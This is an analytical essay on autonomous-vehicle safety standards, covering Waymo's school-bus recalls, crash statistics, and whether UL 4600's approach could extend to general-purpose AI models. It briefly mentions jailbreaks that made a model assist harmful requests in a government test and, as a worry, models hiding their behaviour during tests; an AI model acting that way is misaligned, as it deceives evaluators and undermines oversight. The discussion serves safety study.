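China has set a benchmark that sounds stricter. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that an automated system must be as safe as a "qualified and attentive" human driver doing the same task. The standard covers Level 3 cars, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 cars, which need no human input in designated environments. If a person ignores a request to take over, a Level 3 car must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, even though nothing in the car has failed.

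Whether an automated car counts as safe enough depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Suppose drivers as a whole have 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles, and qualified, attentive drivers have 60. An automated car with 80 would be safer than the average driver but would fail China's comparison. A regulator that asks only for a car "as safe as a human" lets the developer choose the easier benchmark.

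### Koopman's proposal for a regulatory version

In his newsletter, *Autonomous System Safety*, Koopman proposed on 27 May 2025 adapting UL 4600 so that a regulator could use it. He wanted to make the standard "objective and repeatable". Those qualities matter in the US, where the law requires NHTSA to state its vehicle safety standards in objective terms.

An assessment is repeatable if two assessors who read the same safety case reach the same verdict. They would probably agree on whether the developer has kept a hazard log and responded to every mandatory prompt element. They could also agree on whether the measured rate of missed pedestrians is below the regulator's limit. They might well disagree about whether closed-track trials are good enough evidence of how safely a car can stop on a snowy city street.

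If a regulator made the easier checks compulsory, companies could no longer skip an awkward hazard or choose their own limit for missed pedestrians. But a safety case as poor as the Nimrod's might still pass if every entry were filled in. The regulator would therefore also need its own engineers, or assessors who answer to it, to judge whether the evidence is any good.

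## Can hazards in an open environment be found before release?

Much of the evidence about rare hazards doesn't exist until the cars are on the road, so assessors can't judge it before release. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 both allow for this, but they differ on how much a developer can expect to find beforehand.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers use analysis, simulation and road tests to find unknown hazardous scenarios, then change the design to deal with them. Koopman and Widen describe the aim as shrinking the unknown hazardous area until no unreasonable risk remains. They say the method presumes that a developer can write complete enough specifications before deployment.

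The developer may leave some scenarios unidentified but must show that they rarely cause trouble. An acceptance criterion, in ISO's terms, is the level of risk to aim for, which might be one accident per so many kilometres, based on traffic statistics. A validation target is the test result that supports it, such as an endurance run without hazardous behaviour. If the criterion were one dangerous event per 100,000 miles, a run of 300,000 miles without such an event would give about 95% confidence that the car met it.

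The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 extends the work beyond release. It added a clause on the operation phase and mentions monitoring cars in the field. But monitoring has a larger role in the thinking behind UL 4600. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, expect significant uncertainty about risk to remain at release. They write that a developer will know that the car is apparently safe, but not whether it is actually as safe as a human driver.

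### The heavy tail

Koopman expects so much uncertainty because of the heavy-tail argument. The "tail" is the long list of very rare hazards, and it is "heavy" if together they make up a large share of the risk. Comparing two imaginary cars with the same total risk shows why this matters.

| | Car A: a few common hazards | Car B: many rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of hazard | 10 | 10,000 |
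| Rate of each kind | 1 per million miles | 1 per billion miles |
| Total rate | 10 per million miles | 10 per million miles |
| Expected encounters in 10 million test miles | 100 | 100 |
| Kinds met at least once | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Total rate after engineers fix every kind they met | Almost zero | 9.9 per million miles |

The chance of meeting a particular kind of hazard at least once during testing is 1 − e^(−rate × miles). Car A should meet each kind about 10 times, so the chance is 99.995%. Car B should meet each kind an average of 0.01 times, so the chance is about 1%. Both teams encounter hazards the same number of times during testing, and car B's engineers fix ten times as many problems as car A's, but car B ends up only 1% safer than when testing began.

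More driving uncovers hazards slowly. Car B's fleet would need to drive about 693 million miles to meet half of the 10,000 kinds of hazard. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that pace, the distance would take more than six and a half years to cover.

A supporter of ISO 21448 could reasonably reply that car B's team has measured the car's total risk quite well, even though the heavy tail makes that risk hard to reduce. A hundred encounters in 10 million miles are enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%, even though the team has never seen 99% of the hazards. If that rate is acceptable, the team can release the car without finding the rest.

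Test driving works for events that happen often enough to count, but deaths are too rare per mile of human driving. Koopman and Wagner say that even ten million test miles without a serious incident would be a hundred times too few to show that a car is as safe as a typical human driver.

The calculation also assumes that every kind of hazard needs its own fix. Engineers might handle a sofa, a ladder and a dead deer on the road by making the car slow down for any large object it can't identify. If one change handles 1,000 kinds of hazard, car B's prospects are much better than the table suggests.

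Simulation can help too, because engineers can create a rare situation without waiting for it to happen. But they have to think of it first, and a machine-learning system may respond to details they would consider irrelevant. In one of Koopman's hypothetical examples, a car has learned from accidental patterns in its training data to use a person's shirt colour to predict whether they will step into the road. A team could simulate thousands of pedestrians of different sizes, in different weather, and miss this fault because nobody thought to vary shirt colour.

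### Safety performance indicators

If some hazards will only show up after release, the developer needs a way to notice them. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

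An SPI needs all three parts. How smoothly a car corners is useful to measure, but it isn't an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it. A camera's 1% rate of missed objects isn't an SPI either, because whether 1% is acceptable depends on what the other sensors catch.

In a hypothetical safety performance indicator (SPI) for school buses, a bus counts as stopped when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out.

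1. **Claim:** the car wrongly passes a stopped school bus no more than once in 10,000 encounters.
2. **Measurement:** every month, the developer counts encounters and wrongful passes across the whole fleet.
3. **Threshold:** the limit is one in 10,000. The fleet meets 20,000 stopped buses a month, so it should pass no more than two of them on average.
4. **Violation:** one month, the cars pass nine. If the claim were true, a month that bad would happen about once in 4,000 months, so the developer should conclude that the claim is false.
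5. **Repair:** engineers trace the mistakes to a software update and correct it. They also find that the safety case relied on bus tests from before the update, so they change the argument to require new tests after every update.

Three passes in a month would have been weak evidence, since a fleet exactly at the limit would have three or more in about a third of months. Koopman and Kane make a similar point about a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. A single incident might be the one the budget allows, so the developer has to look at the history of the whole fleet.

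The developer also needs evidence that the repair worked. To be 95% confident that the rate is back under one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 encounters without a wrongful pass, which takes six weeks of driving.

An SPI can reveal a hazard that nobody listed, because it measures whether the car passed a school bus, regardless of the cause. However, the pass has to be detected. If the car mistakes the bus for a parked truck, its log may not record an encounter with a school bus, and the developer's figures will look better than they should. A camera on the bus would record the pass even if the car misidentified the bus.

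### The 2026 crash study

The best independent evidence that a developer can release a fairly safe car comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared crashes of driverless cars with those of human drivers in the same areas and years.

Crash rates for automated vehicles and human drivers are difficult to compare because companies must report even minor bumps involving automated vehicles to the federal government, while many human drivers never report theirs. Researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Mileage figures were available only for Waymo, so the crash rates cover only its cars.

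Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 4.06 per million for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. With only 64 crashes, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6 per million, still far below the human rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* also reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

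The result varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistency about which crashes count as police-reportable.

The type of driving also matters. 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), relaying the news site Electrek, reports that the cars didn't use freeways and that they drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Empty cars have nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury figure. A study without freeway driving also couldn't have predicted Waymo's closed-lane incidents.

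The crash rate provides some evidence about unlisted hazards because it includes crashes from every cause, including those Waymo's engineers hadn't thought of. The hazards they missed therefore can't have been causing police-reportable crashes at anywhere near the human rate. This supports the view that developers can reduce the remaining risk to a reasonable level without finding every hazard.

But Waymo monitored its cars and updated their software throughout those three and a half years, so some of the low rate may come from lessons it learned on public roads. The study can't separate the effect of those lessons from the effect of what Waymo knew on the first day, and the two standards disagree about that initial knowledge.

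### The school bus failures

Waymo's trouble with school buses began after the period the study covers. The company gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, a sensible aim given how often robotaxis have obstructed fire crews. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. A car waiting for a stopped school bus could now classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road, while children might still be crossing.

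| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The new software reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September 2025 | Field monitoring records the first known case; on the same date, a Waymo car in Atlanta drives around a bus as students get off |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a correction |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
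| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus in Austin as students board |
| 25 March 2026 | Another Waymo car passes an Austin bus |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from before it finished the correction, and no collisions. Austin's school district counted 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

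The January case had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a car that stopped correctly and sent a remote worker a query about whether there was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the August software could not have prevented that answer. An SPI that counted wrongful passes would have detected both failures, but a check for the August software fault would have missed the January failure.

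Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning. Austin reports thousands of such violations in a school year, and School Bus Fleet says officials attribute the vast majority to people. But there are far more human drivers than robotaxis. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis.

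The school bus failures are poor evidence for the heavy tail. Anyone who has taken an American driving test knows to stop for school buses, and a developer can stage the situation on a closed road. Nobody seems to have foreseen how the new predictions would interact with a feature intended as a courtesy, but a few hundred simulated bus stops might have exposed the mistake before the August release.

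Other Waymo recalls also involve ordinary hazards. One involved flooded roads, and another, which Rivers reported on 30 November, covers 4,488 vehicles that might not stay stopped when a police officer signals them to. However, recalls are a biased sample. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA looks for behaviour it can associate with a pattern of loss events, and a hazard that occurs once in a billion miles won't form a pattern for a long time.

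The failures are better evidence that a good safety record doesn't show that new software is safe. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. According to the company, the fault first appeared after the August release, in which case the earlier miles gave no warning of it. NHTSA wrote in October that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely, which would mean that monitoring had missed them.

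Learning after release only partly worked. Waymo's monitoring found the first known case within about a week of the wide release, and the correction reached every affected car eight weeks later. But violations continued into the spring. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Some violations may have gone uncited, because a citation requires somebody to catch the car.

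### Learning at the public's expense

Learning from cars in service exposes the public to hazards while the company is still finding them, and the children in Austin didn't agree to help find a software fault. The Center for Auto Safety's podcast episode *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises Waymo for repeated school bus mistakes and for vague talk of "learning" in connection with its recall.

Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, answered in December 2025 that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, and promised "continuous improvement", according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, argues in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people demand perfection of robotaxis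 while tolerating the deaths human drivers cause. A reader of Koopman's newsletter asked him whether fewer deaths overall would be worth some weakness in rare situations.

Waymo had options between running robotaxis with this fault and running none at all, which weakens that reply. Austin's school district asked the company only to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined, saying that its corrections were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Koopman points out that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used the buses' published positions to avoid them. Any of these measures would have kept most of the benefit of the service.

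A developer can also limit exposure by releasing new software to a few cars first. Suppose a fault causes one dangerous event per million miles in a fleet that drives two million miles a week. If the repair takes eight weeks, the fault will cause about 16 more events in that time, or 0.8 if only 5% of the cars have the new software. But those cars would take an average of ten weeks to have their first event, so the company would have to wait longer before trusting an update. A small trial would almost certainly miss a hazard that occurs once in a billion miles.

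Discovering some hazards on public roads is therefore unavoidable if developers release these cars at all, and ISO 21448 reflects this in its clause on the operation phase. Continuing to drive in the same conditions once the developer knows about the fault is much harder to defend. An SPI would be more useful if the safety case also stated what the fleet must stop doing when a measurement crosses its threshold.

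### What data would settle the dispute

The most useful data may be the developer's own record of the hazards its car has met. The share of encounters that involve a kind of hazard seen only once is a good estimate of how much of the total hazard rate comes from kinds the team hasn't met yet. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. In the heavy-tail example, it would be close to zero for car A, whose team meets the same ten hazards again and again, and about 99% for car B, whose team meets something new in almost every encounter.

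If developers published that share as their fleets grew, outsiders could see which car real robotaxis resemble. A falling share would support the idea that developers can find most hazards before a wide release, while one that stayed high after hundreds of millions of miles would support Koopman's view. But someone independent would have to decide what counts as the same kind. A company could call the September and January school bus failures one kind, because the car passed a bus both times, or two, because the causes differed.

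For each failure in service, investigators would also need to know whether the developer had logged the hazard before release and whether a practical test would have revealed it. The NTSB's final report may show this for the Austin cases, although Koopman expected it to take one to two years.

Crash rates would be more informative if companies broke them down by software version and driving conditions. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, criticises models that use one average rate for all conditions. He finds that a fleet's predicted accident rate can rise even after an accident-free period if the cars have started driving more in conditions where they have little experience.

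The figures need to include dangerous behaviour that didn't end in a crash and the number of opportunities for it. In its November filing, NHTSA says that "a majority" of the Waymo school bus incidents came after the software fix, but the total is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Without the total and the number of school buses the cars met before and after November 2025, outsiders can't work out how much the fix helped. Cameras on school buses could supply those counts for both robotaxis and human drivers.

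## The case for applying UL 4600's approach to general-purpose AI models

Hazard logs, checklists and safety performance indicators could in principle help the developer of any product, including a large language model. But whether UL 4600 already applies to such a model depends on the wording of the standard's scope.

### What the current text covers

ANSI describes the 2020 edition as a "generalized autonomous system standard framework" that uses light road vehicles as its concrete example. The scope of the 2022 edition begins with almost the same words. Many of the 2020 edition's prompt elements would suit other ground vehicles and even other kinds of autonomous system, but the panel did not specifically try to write lists for those systems or to separate the general entries from those about roads.

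The wording of the scope changed in 2023, and UL now gives it as vehicles that can operate in an autonomous mode. The title still refers to "autonomous products", and ULSE announced in a press release that the third edition continues to cover "other products that operate without human supervision". This is hard to reconcile with the scope. If a law or contract required conformity with the third edition, the scope would be much better evidence of who had to comply than the press release.

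Even the older wording would have fit a chat service poorly. The standard assumes a product operates on its own from a well-defined initial state to a well-defined end state. A robotaxi trip fits that description, since the passenger chooses a destination and the car drives there on its own. In a chat, the user reads each answer and decides what to do next. An AI agent isn't a vehicle, but one that works unattended on a software project comes closer to the description because its work has a starting point and a finish.

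A general-purpose model can still come under UL 4600 if a company builds it into a vehicle. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that developers are already working to put language models, and related models that interpret images, into self-driving cars. The table applies the third edition's scope to several uses.

| Use of a general-purpose model | Does UL 4600 cover it? |
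|---|---|
| It interprets camera images inside a driverless car | Yes, as part of the item |
| It plans the car's route from a remote server | Yes; UL counts a cloud-based route planner as part of the item |
| Engineers use it to write the car's software | Yes, as an engineering tool whose defects could make the car unsafe |
| It controls a household robot | No, although the 2020 edition offered a framework for such products |
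| It answers questions in a chat service | No |

Where the answer is yes, the safety case covers only the model's effect on the vehicle's safety. For a model in a car, the developer has to consider the sudden braking that could follow if it reports roadworks that aren't there, but not whether it would help somebody write a computer virus.

UL 4600's scope could widen again. UL intends to let standards for other end products refer to UL 4600 or require it, so a future standard for cleaning robots might do so. The committee could also change the text, but CPSC's notice of the committee's April 2025 meeting doesn't mention general-purpose models. It lists a task group's findings on implementation challenges.

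### UL's separate document for AI products

UL already has a different document, UL 3115, for products that contain AI. The testing and certification company UL Solutions (2025) published it on 31 October 2025 as an "outline of investigation", its term for criteria it writes when a new technology has no established UL standard. The committee that first met in June 2026 is working on a full standard with the same number.

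UL 3115 assessments cover robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, safety, security and freedom from bias. Several of these have little to do with malfunctions. A program that screens job applicants can be unfair to older people while running exactly as its programmers intended. In that respect UL 3115 is closer to UL 4600 than to ISO 26262. But UL Solutions describes qualities a product should have rather than listing hazards as UL 4600's prompt elements do, so it's difficult to say which particular dangers an assessor would ask about.

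UL 3115 also depends on a known use. According to UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*, an assessor judges whether a product has appropriate safety measures for its intended use and risk profile. The assessor works entirely from documents that the customer submits. UL Solutions emphasises monitoring and recertification because AI systems change.

The products that have gone through the process have well-defined jobs. One is a component from the energy company Qcells that recommends how to manage power in data centres, and UL Solutions says an operator must approve its recommendations. Another is a smart-building platform from Omniconn, which UL Solutions says manages energy loads and coordinates fire and life-safety signals. A company could seek the same kind of assessment for a product built on a language model. Assessing the model itself would be harder, because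 the assessor would have to know what it was for.

### Harm from a system that works as intended

Nobody appears to have proposed UL 4600 itself as a standard for general-purpose AI models, so the case for extending its approach has to draw on arguments for parts of it, usually made with other standards in mind.

The best argument is that these models can hurt people without malfunctioning. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child, and it replies with a plausible but dangerous dose. The servers are running normally, and the model has produced a likely, helpful-sounding answer, as it was trained to do. To decide whether this was a malfunction under ISO 26262, an engineer would have to compare the answer with the design intent, and "give helpful answers" is too vague for that. UL 4600's definitions start from the loss, so an injury to the child would count whether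 or not the model had malfunctioned.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, makes a similar point about "value alignment", the aim of matching an AI system's goals to human values. She considers alignment a kind of system requirement because it describes what somebody wants the system to do. Safety engineers also have to ask who might get hurt if the system does exactly that. Khlaaf thinks AI developers have avoided this question by treating a system as safe if it works as intended.

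Koopman said much the same about ordinary software in Embedded's *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, a podcast episode about his book *Embodied AI Safety*. He pointed out that code with no defects can still implement dangerous requirements. His example was a rental scooter that locks its brake when its software registers the rider as not having paid, without checking whether the scooter is moving. Fixing errors in the payment software would make this happen less often, but the requirement would still be dangerous.

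#### A model that learned to change doses too quickly

Habli and colleagues describe an experiment on a medical model that shows what a search for hazards can add. The model recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change in dose can harm the patient, so the researchers counted how often the model recommended a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses. It did so in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients.

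The researchers then retrained the model with information about how much the dose was changing, and added a penalty to its training objective:

penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for any change up to 0.75. Above that it grows in proportion to the excess, so a change of 1.25 receives twice the penalty of a change of 1.0. λ weights the penalty against the model's other objectives. After retraining, the model recommended large changes in 8% of cases, which was a big improvement but still nearly three times the clinicians' rate.

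The original model had learned a strategy that scored well in training, and nothing in its training indicated that sudden changes were dangerous, so its behavior wasn't a malfunction. The researchers found the problem because they started from a way patients could be harmed and checked whether the model caused that harm. They knew which harm to look for because the model had only one job. Using the same method on a language model would require a much longer list of harms.

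Older methods for finding faults would help less. Khlaaf explains that hardware safety techniques rely on measured rates of random failure, such as how often a component wears out. Software fails because of its design, and in machine learning the design determines how a model learns but not what it will learn.

### Misuse and forbidden uses

UL 4600 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse. This matters for a general-purpose model because someone who asks it for help breaking into a company's network may get a correct, well-written answer, which a malfunction-based analysis would not count as a failure. ISO 21448 may not cover this case either, since it excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use.

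The entries on misuse would need a lot of work, though, because the standard leaves out most of information security. People attack language models with "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Habli and colleagues cite a pre-release test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model from the AI company Anthropic, by British and American government institutes. The American institute found that jailbreaks could make the model assist with potentially harmful requests. A UL 4600-style checklist for models would have to cover such attacks in detail.

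UL 4600's rule about exclusions would be easier to transfer. A developer who leaves snow out of the operational design domain still has to argue that unexpected snow won't create an unacceptable risk. By the same reasoning, an AI company couldn't deal with medical harm just by writing "not for medical advice" in its terms of use.

1. Despite the terms, 1% of conversations ask for medical advice, which makes 1 million a day.
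2. One in 10,000 of those conversations includes dangerously wrong advice, which makes 100 a day.
3. One in 100 users who get such advice follows it and is injured.
4. The result is one injury a day, or 365 a year, from a use that the company has forbidden.

UL's argument about snow relies partly on snow being rare where the cars operate. An AI company couldn't argue that medical questions are rare, because people ask them all the time. It would have to show that the model recognises such questions and responds safely, or that very few people are harmed by the answers.

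### Checklists for new kinds of harm

A committee could write prompt elements for language models the way UL's panel wrote them for cars. Koopman has already started on the subject, although he wasn't writing a checklist for a standard.

His main interest is "embodied AI", or AI that acts in the physical world. At a conference in June 2026, he described it as anything with a computer that has AI in it and can affect the outside world (James, 2026, *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*). His examples included robotaxis, smart medical devices, household robots and humanoid robots. That range is much wider than what UL 4600 now covers, but it doesn't obviously include a chatbot that only produces text.

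In a five-part series of newsletter posts in May and June 2025, however, Koopman listed several harms that AI can cause without a physical body. *A practical list of embodied AI safety* names generative AI, including large language models, as a source of harmful synthetic content. The table's left column lists the subjects of the five posts, and the right column shows how a committee might turn each into a prompt element.

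| Koopman's concern | A possible prompt element for a language model |
|---|---|
| Evading accountability | If the model causes harm through another company's product, who is responsible for investigating? |
| Evading transparency | Can an injured person find out which version of the model gave the answer? |
| Creating harmful content | Could a user produce a convincing fake recording of a real person? |
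| Polluting the information space | Could the model invent a source that other people then repeat as genuine? |
| Other ethical issues | Does any group bear the risks of the model without getting the benefits? |

Most of these harms would fit poorly within UL 4600's idea of a loss. A fake recording can ruin somebody's career without injuring them or damaging their property. Koopman and Widen's proposed definition, which adds negative effects on society, would cover such harms better than the current one.

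Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) also find, in *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, that policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles can't manage the full range of concerns, which includes surveillance and societal disruption as well as physical harm. This supports writing new lists, and suggests that a committee couldn't just take UL 4600 and replace "car" with "robot".

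### Limits on use and limits on capability

People who want safety cases or risk assessments for AI have limited what these must cover in two quite different ways.

Khlaaf would carry over the ODD. Writing for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, when GPT-3 and Bard were among the leading examples of general models, she argued that assessors couldn't evaluate the risks of such models because the number of possible applications was so large. She proposed that developers describe each application under five headings:

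- the application or domain, such as human health or law
- the people involved, including users, the people whose data the system processes and anyone meant to supervise it
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as its training data or its interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language
- assets, such as data, computing power and money

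Suppose a clinic wants a language model to translate patients' descriptions of their symptoms. The domain is human health, the people include patients and doctors, and the vector might be the text that patients type. Combining these with "language" could lead the team assessing the model to ask whether it mistranslates some languages more often than others. The team would then rate each hazard by its probability and severity. If the clinic later wanted the model to draft prescriptions, it would need another assessment.

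Khlaaf recommended building the risk-rating method on MIL-STD-882E, a military standard that teams can also use under UL 4600, so the two approaches could be used together. But Khlaaf proposed a form of risk assessment and a way to define an application, not a complete safety case modeled on UL 4600.

Others have since applied the concept to AI outside cars. Ryan and McDermid (2024) report in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that many safety standards for AI and autonomous systems propose a detailed, formal description of the operating domain. Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* draws on ODDs for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. These efforts mostly concern systems with a particular job, so they are only indirect evidence that an ODD would work for a general-purpose model.

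Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, don't require a particular job. "Frontier AI" is their term for the most capable general-purpose systems, and they accept that the context for such a system will often be widespread release, with many users doing whatever they like. Their illustrative safety case limits what the model can do instead of what people may use it for. It goes roughly like this:

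1. **Objective:** the chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths stays below 1 in 10 million per year.
2. **Argument:** the system isn't capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tries.
3. **Evidence:** experts identify the dangerous capabilities that would be needed, and tests show that the system doesn't have them.
4. **Expiry:** the case allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around the model. After that, the developer has to write a new one.

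Buhl and colleagues don't expect this argument to last, because more capable models will eventually fail step 3. Developers would then have to show that their safeguards work or that the model won't use its dangerous capabilities, and in 2024 there were no well-established methods for doing either.

UL 4600's approach would also count smaller harms. A model whose wrong medical answers killed 50 people a year, one at a time, could meet the objective in step 1, since no single event would kill 1,000. In a UL 4600 safety case, each of those deaths would be a loss and count towards the total risk. Buhl and colleagues focused on catastrophes because AI companies' safety policies do, but they say that safety cases could address other risks too.

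Buhl and colleagues also want developers to keep checking a safety case after release. For example, if the case includes an estimate of how often the model refuses harmful requests, the developer should track the actual rate. This resembles an SPI without a threshold. They cite UL 4600 only as an example of guidance that could make safety cases cheaper to write and easier to review.

### Connecting the model to the product

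Habli and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of York, try to combine the two approaches. They object that work on frontier AI safety cases has concentrated almost exclusively on large-scale risks, and has left major gaps around the immediate harm that a model can do inside a product. Their BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") is a template for one safety case with four connected parts:

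- An ethical argument weighs safety against matters such as privacy and human autonomy, and asks whether the benefits and risks fall fairly on different people.
- A system argument covers the whole product in its setting, both inside and outside its intended operating conditions.
- A third part deals with any model that developers trained for a specific purpose, such as recognising pedestrians.
- A fourth part deals with any general-purpose model, and argues for each dangerous capability that the model lacks it or that safeguards control it.

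The system argument is the closest to UL 4600, because it starts from hazards and includes the people and procedures around the AI. Habli and colleagues give an example from intensive care. Nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before they give a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may give the order verbally and write the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would follow the official procedure, but could delay a drug that the patient needs immediately. Like the robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine, it would do harm by working as designed. Testing the model alone would not reveal this danger, because it comes from how the ward works.

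The ethical argument goes further than UL 4600 and would rule out arrangements that expose some groups to the risks without giving them any of the benefits. Koopman and Widen want a similar rule for cars that save lives overall but kill more pedestrians.

Habli and colleagues think some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying wherever a model is used, so its developer should rule them out with high confidence before its use is known. They would leave the assessment of safety risk until someone has decided where the model will be used and what for. If a hospital bought a product built on a language model, the model's developer could supply the evidence about dangerous capabilities, and the product's maker could analyse what happens on the ward.

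## Can hazards be analysed without a fixed use and environment?

A hospital can analyse a product's hazards on its wards because it knows who will use the product there and for what. The company that trained the underlying language model usually doesn't. It may have thousands of business customers, and some of them will think of new uses after the model's release. The main argument against extending UL 4600's approach to general-purpose models is that a safety case concerns a given application in a given environment, and the model's developer knows neither in full.

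*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses a humanoid robot to show how much the setting matters. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on how hard it can push. In a factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. An engineer therefore can't tell which protection matters more without knowing where the robot will be used.

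Engineers sometimes analyse a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues found this analysis difficult even for an electric car's motor, which had only a few possible arrangements and always did the same job of turning wheels. A carmaker might drive all four wheels or only the rear ones, with one motor per wheel or one for the whole rear axle, and covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design.

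Like Khlaaf, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers would have to consider every possible use of a general-purpose model to predict its hazards. They add that such a model should perhaps meet a higher standard, even though doing so is harder, because it handles more requests than any single application.

Nobody can list everything a driverless car will meet either, and UL 4600 allows for this, as a supporter of extending the standard can point out. But a car can hurt people in only a few ways, however strange the situation, such as by hitting them, trapping them or blocking an ambulance, so engineers can start from those harms and work backwards. A language model can contribute to almost any harm that people can do with text or software, so its developer lacks a short list of harms as well as a complete list of situations.

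### UL 4600's parts, one by one

The objection is much stronger against some parts of the standard than others.

| Part of UL 4600 | For a driverless car | For a general-purpose model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item boundary | The item includes everything the car's safety relies on, such as maps and a help desk | Safety also relies on other companies' products, which the developer can't inspect | Needs replacement, with one boundary around the model and its safeguards and another around each product |
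| Defined start and end states | A trip runs from one place to another | A conversation can change subject and stop anywhere | Fails, except for tasks with a clear finish |
| Operational design domain | The developer lists roads, weather and speeds | Users can raise any subject | Needs replacement, perhaps by limits on access and capability |
| Prompt elements | The lists cover hazards such as snow and fire scenes | A committee could write lists for models | Carries over, with new entries |
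| Summed risk | The developer adds up the risks from all hazards | The developer doesn't know how often a mistake causes harm in each product | Fails for the model, but works for a single product |
| Safety performance indicators | The fleet reports events such as passing a school bus | The developer can count only what it can observe | Carries over in part |

Summed risk fails because the same mistake can be harmless in one product and deadly in another. For each product, the calculation would be:

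expected injuries = answers × error rate × chance that an error injures someone

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gets 1 answer in 1,000 wrong. A recipe app uses it for a million answers a month, and one error in a million injures somebody, so the app causes 0.001 injuries a month. A drug-dose calculator uses it for only 10,000 answers a month, but one error in 100 injures somebody, so it causes 0.1 injuries a month. The calculator accounts for about 1% of the answers and 99% of the injuries. The model's developer can count the answers and estimate the error rate, but only someone who knows the two products could supply the share of errors that injure somebody.

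Safety performance indicators have a similar problem. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can count refusals or suspicious requests and set thresholds for them, but it usually can't see whether a user followed the model's advice. If it lets other people run the model on their own computers, it may not see any of their requests or the model's responses.

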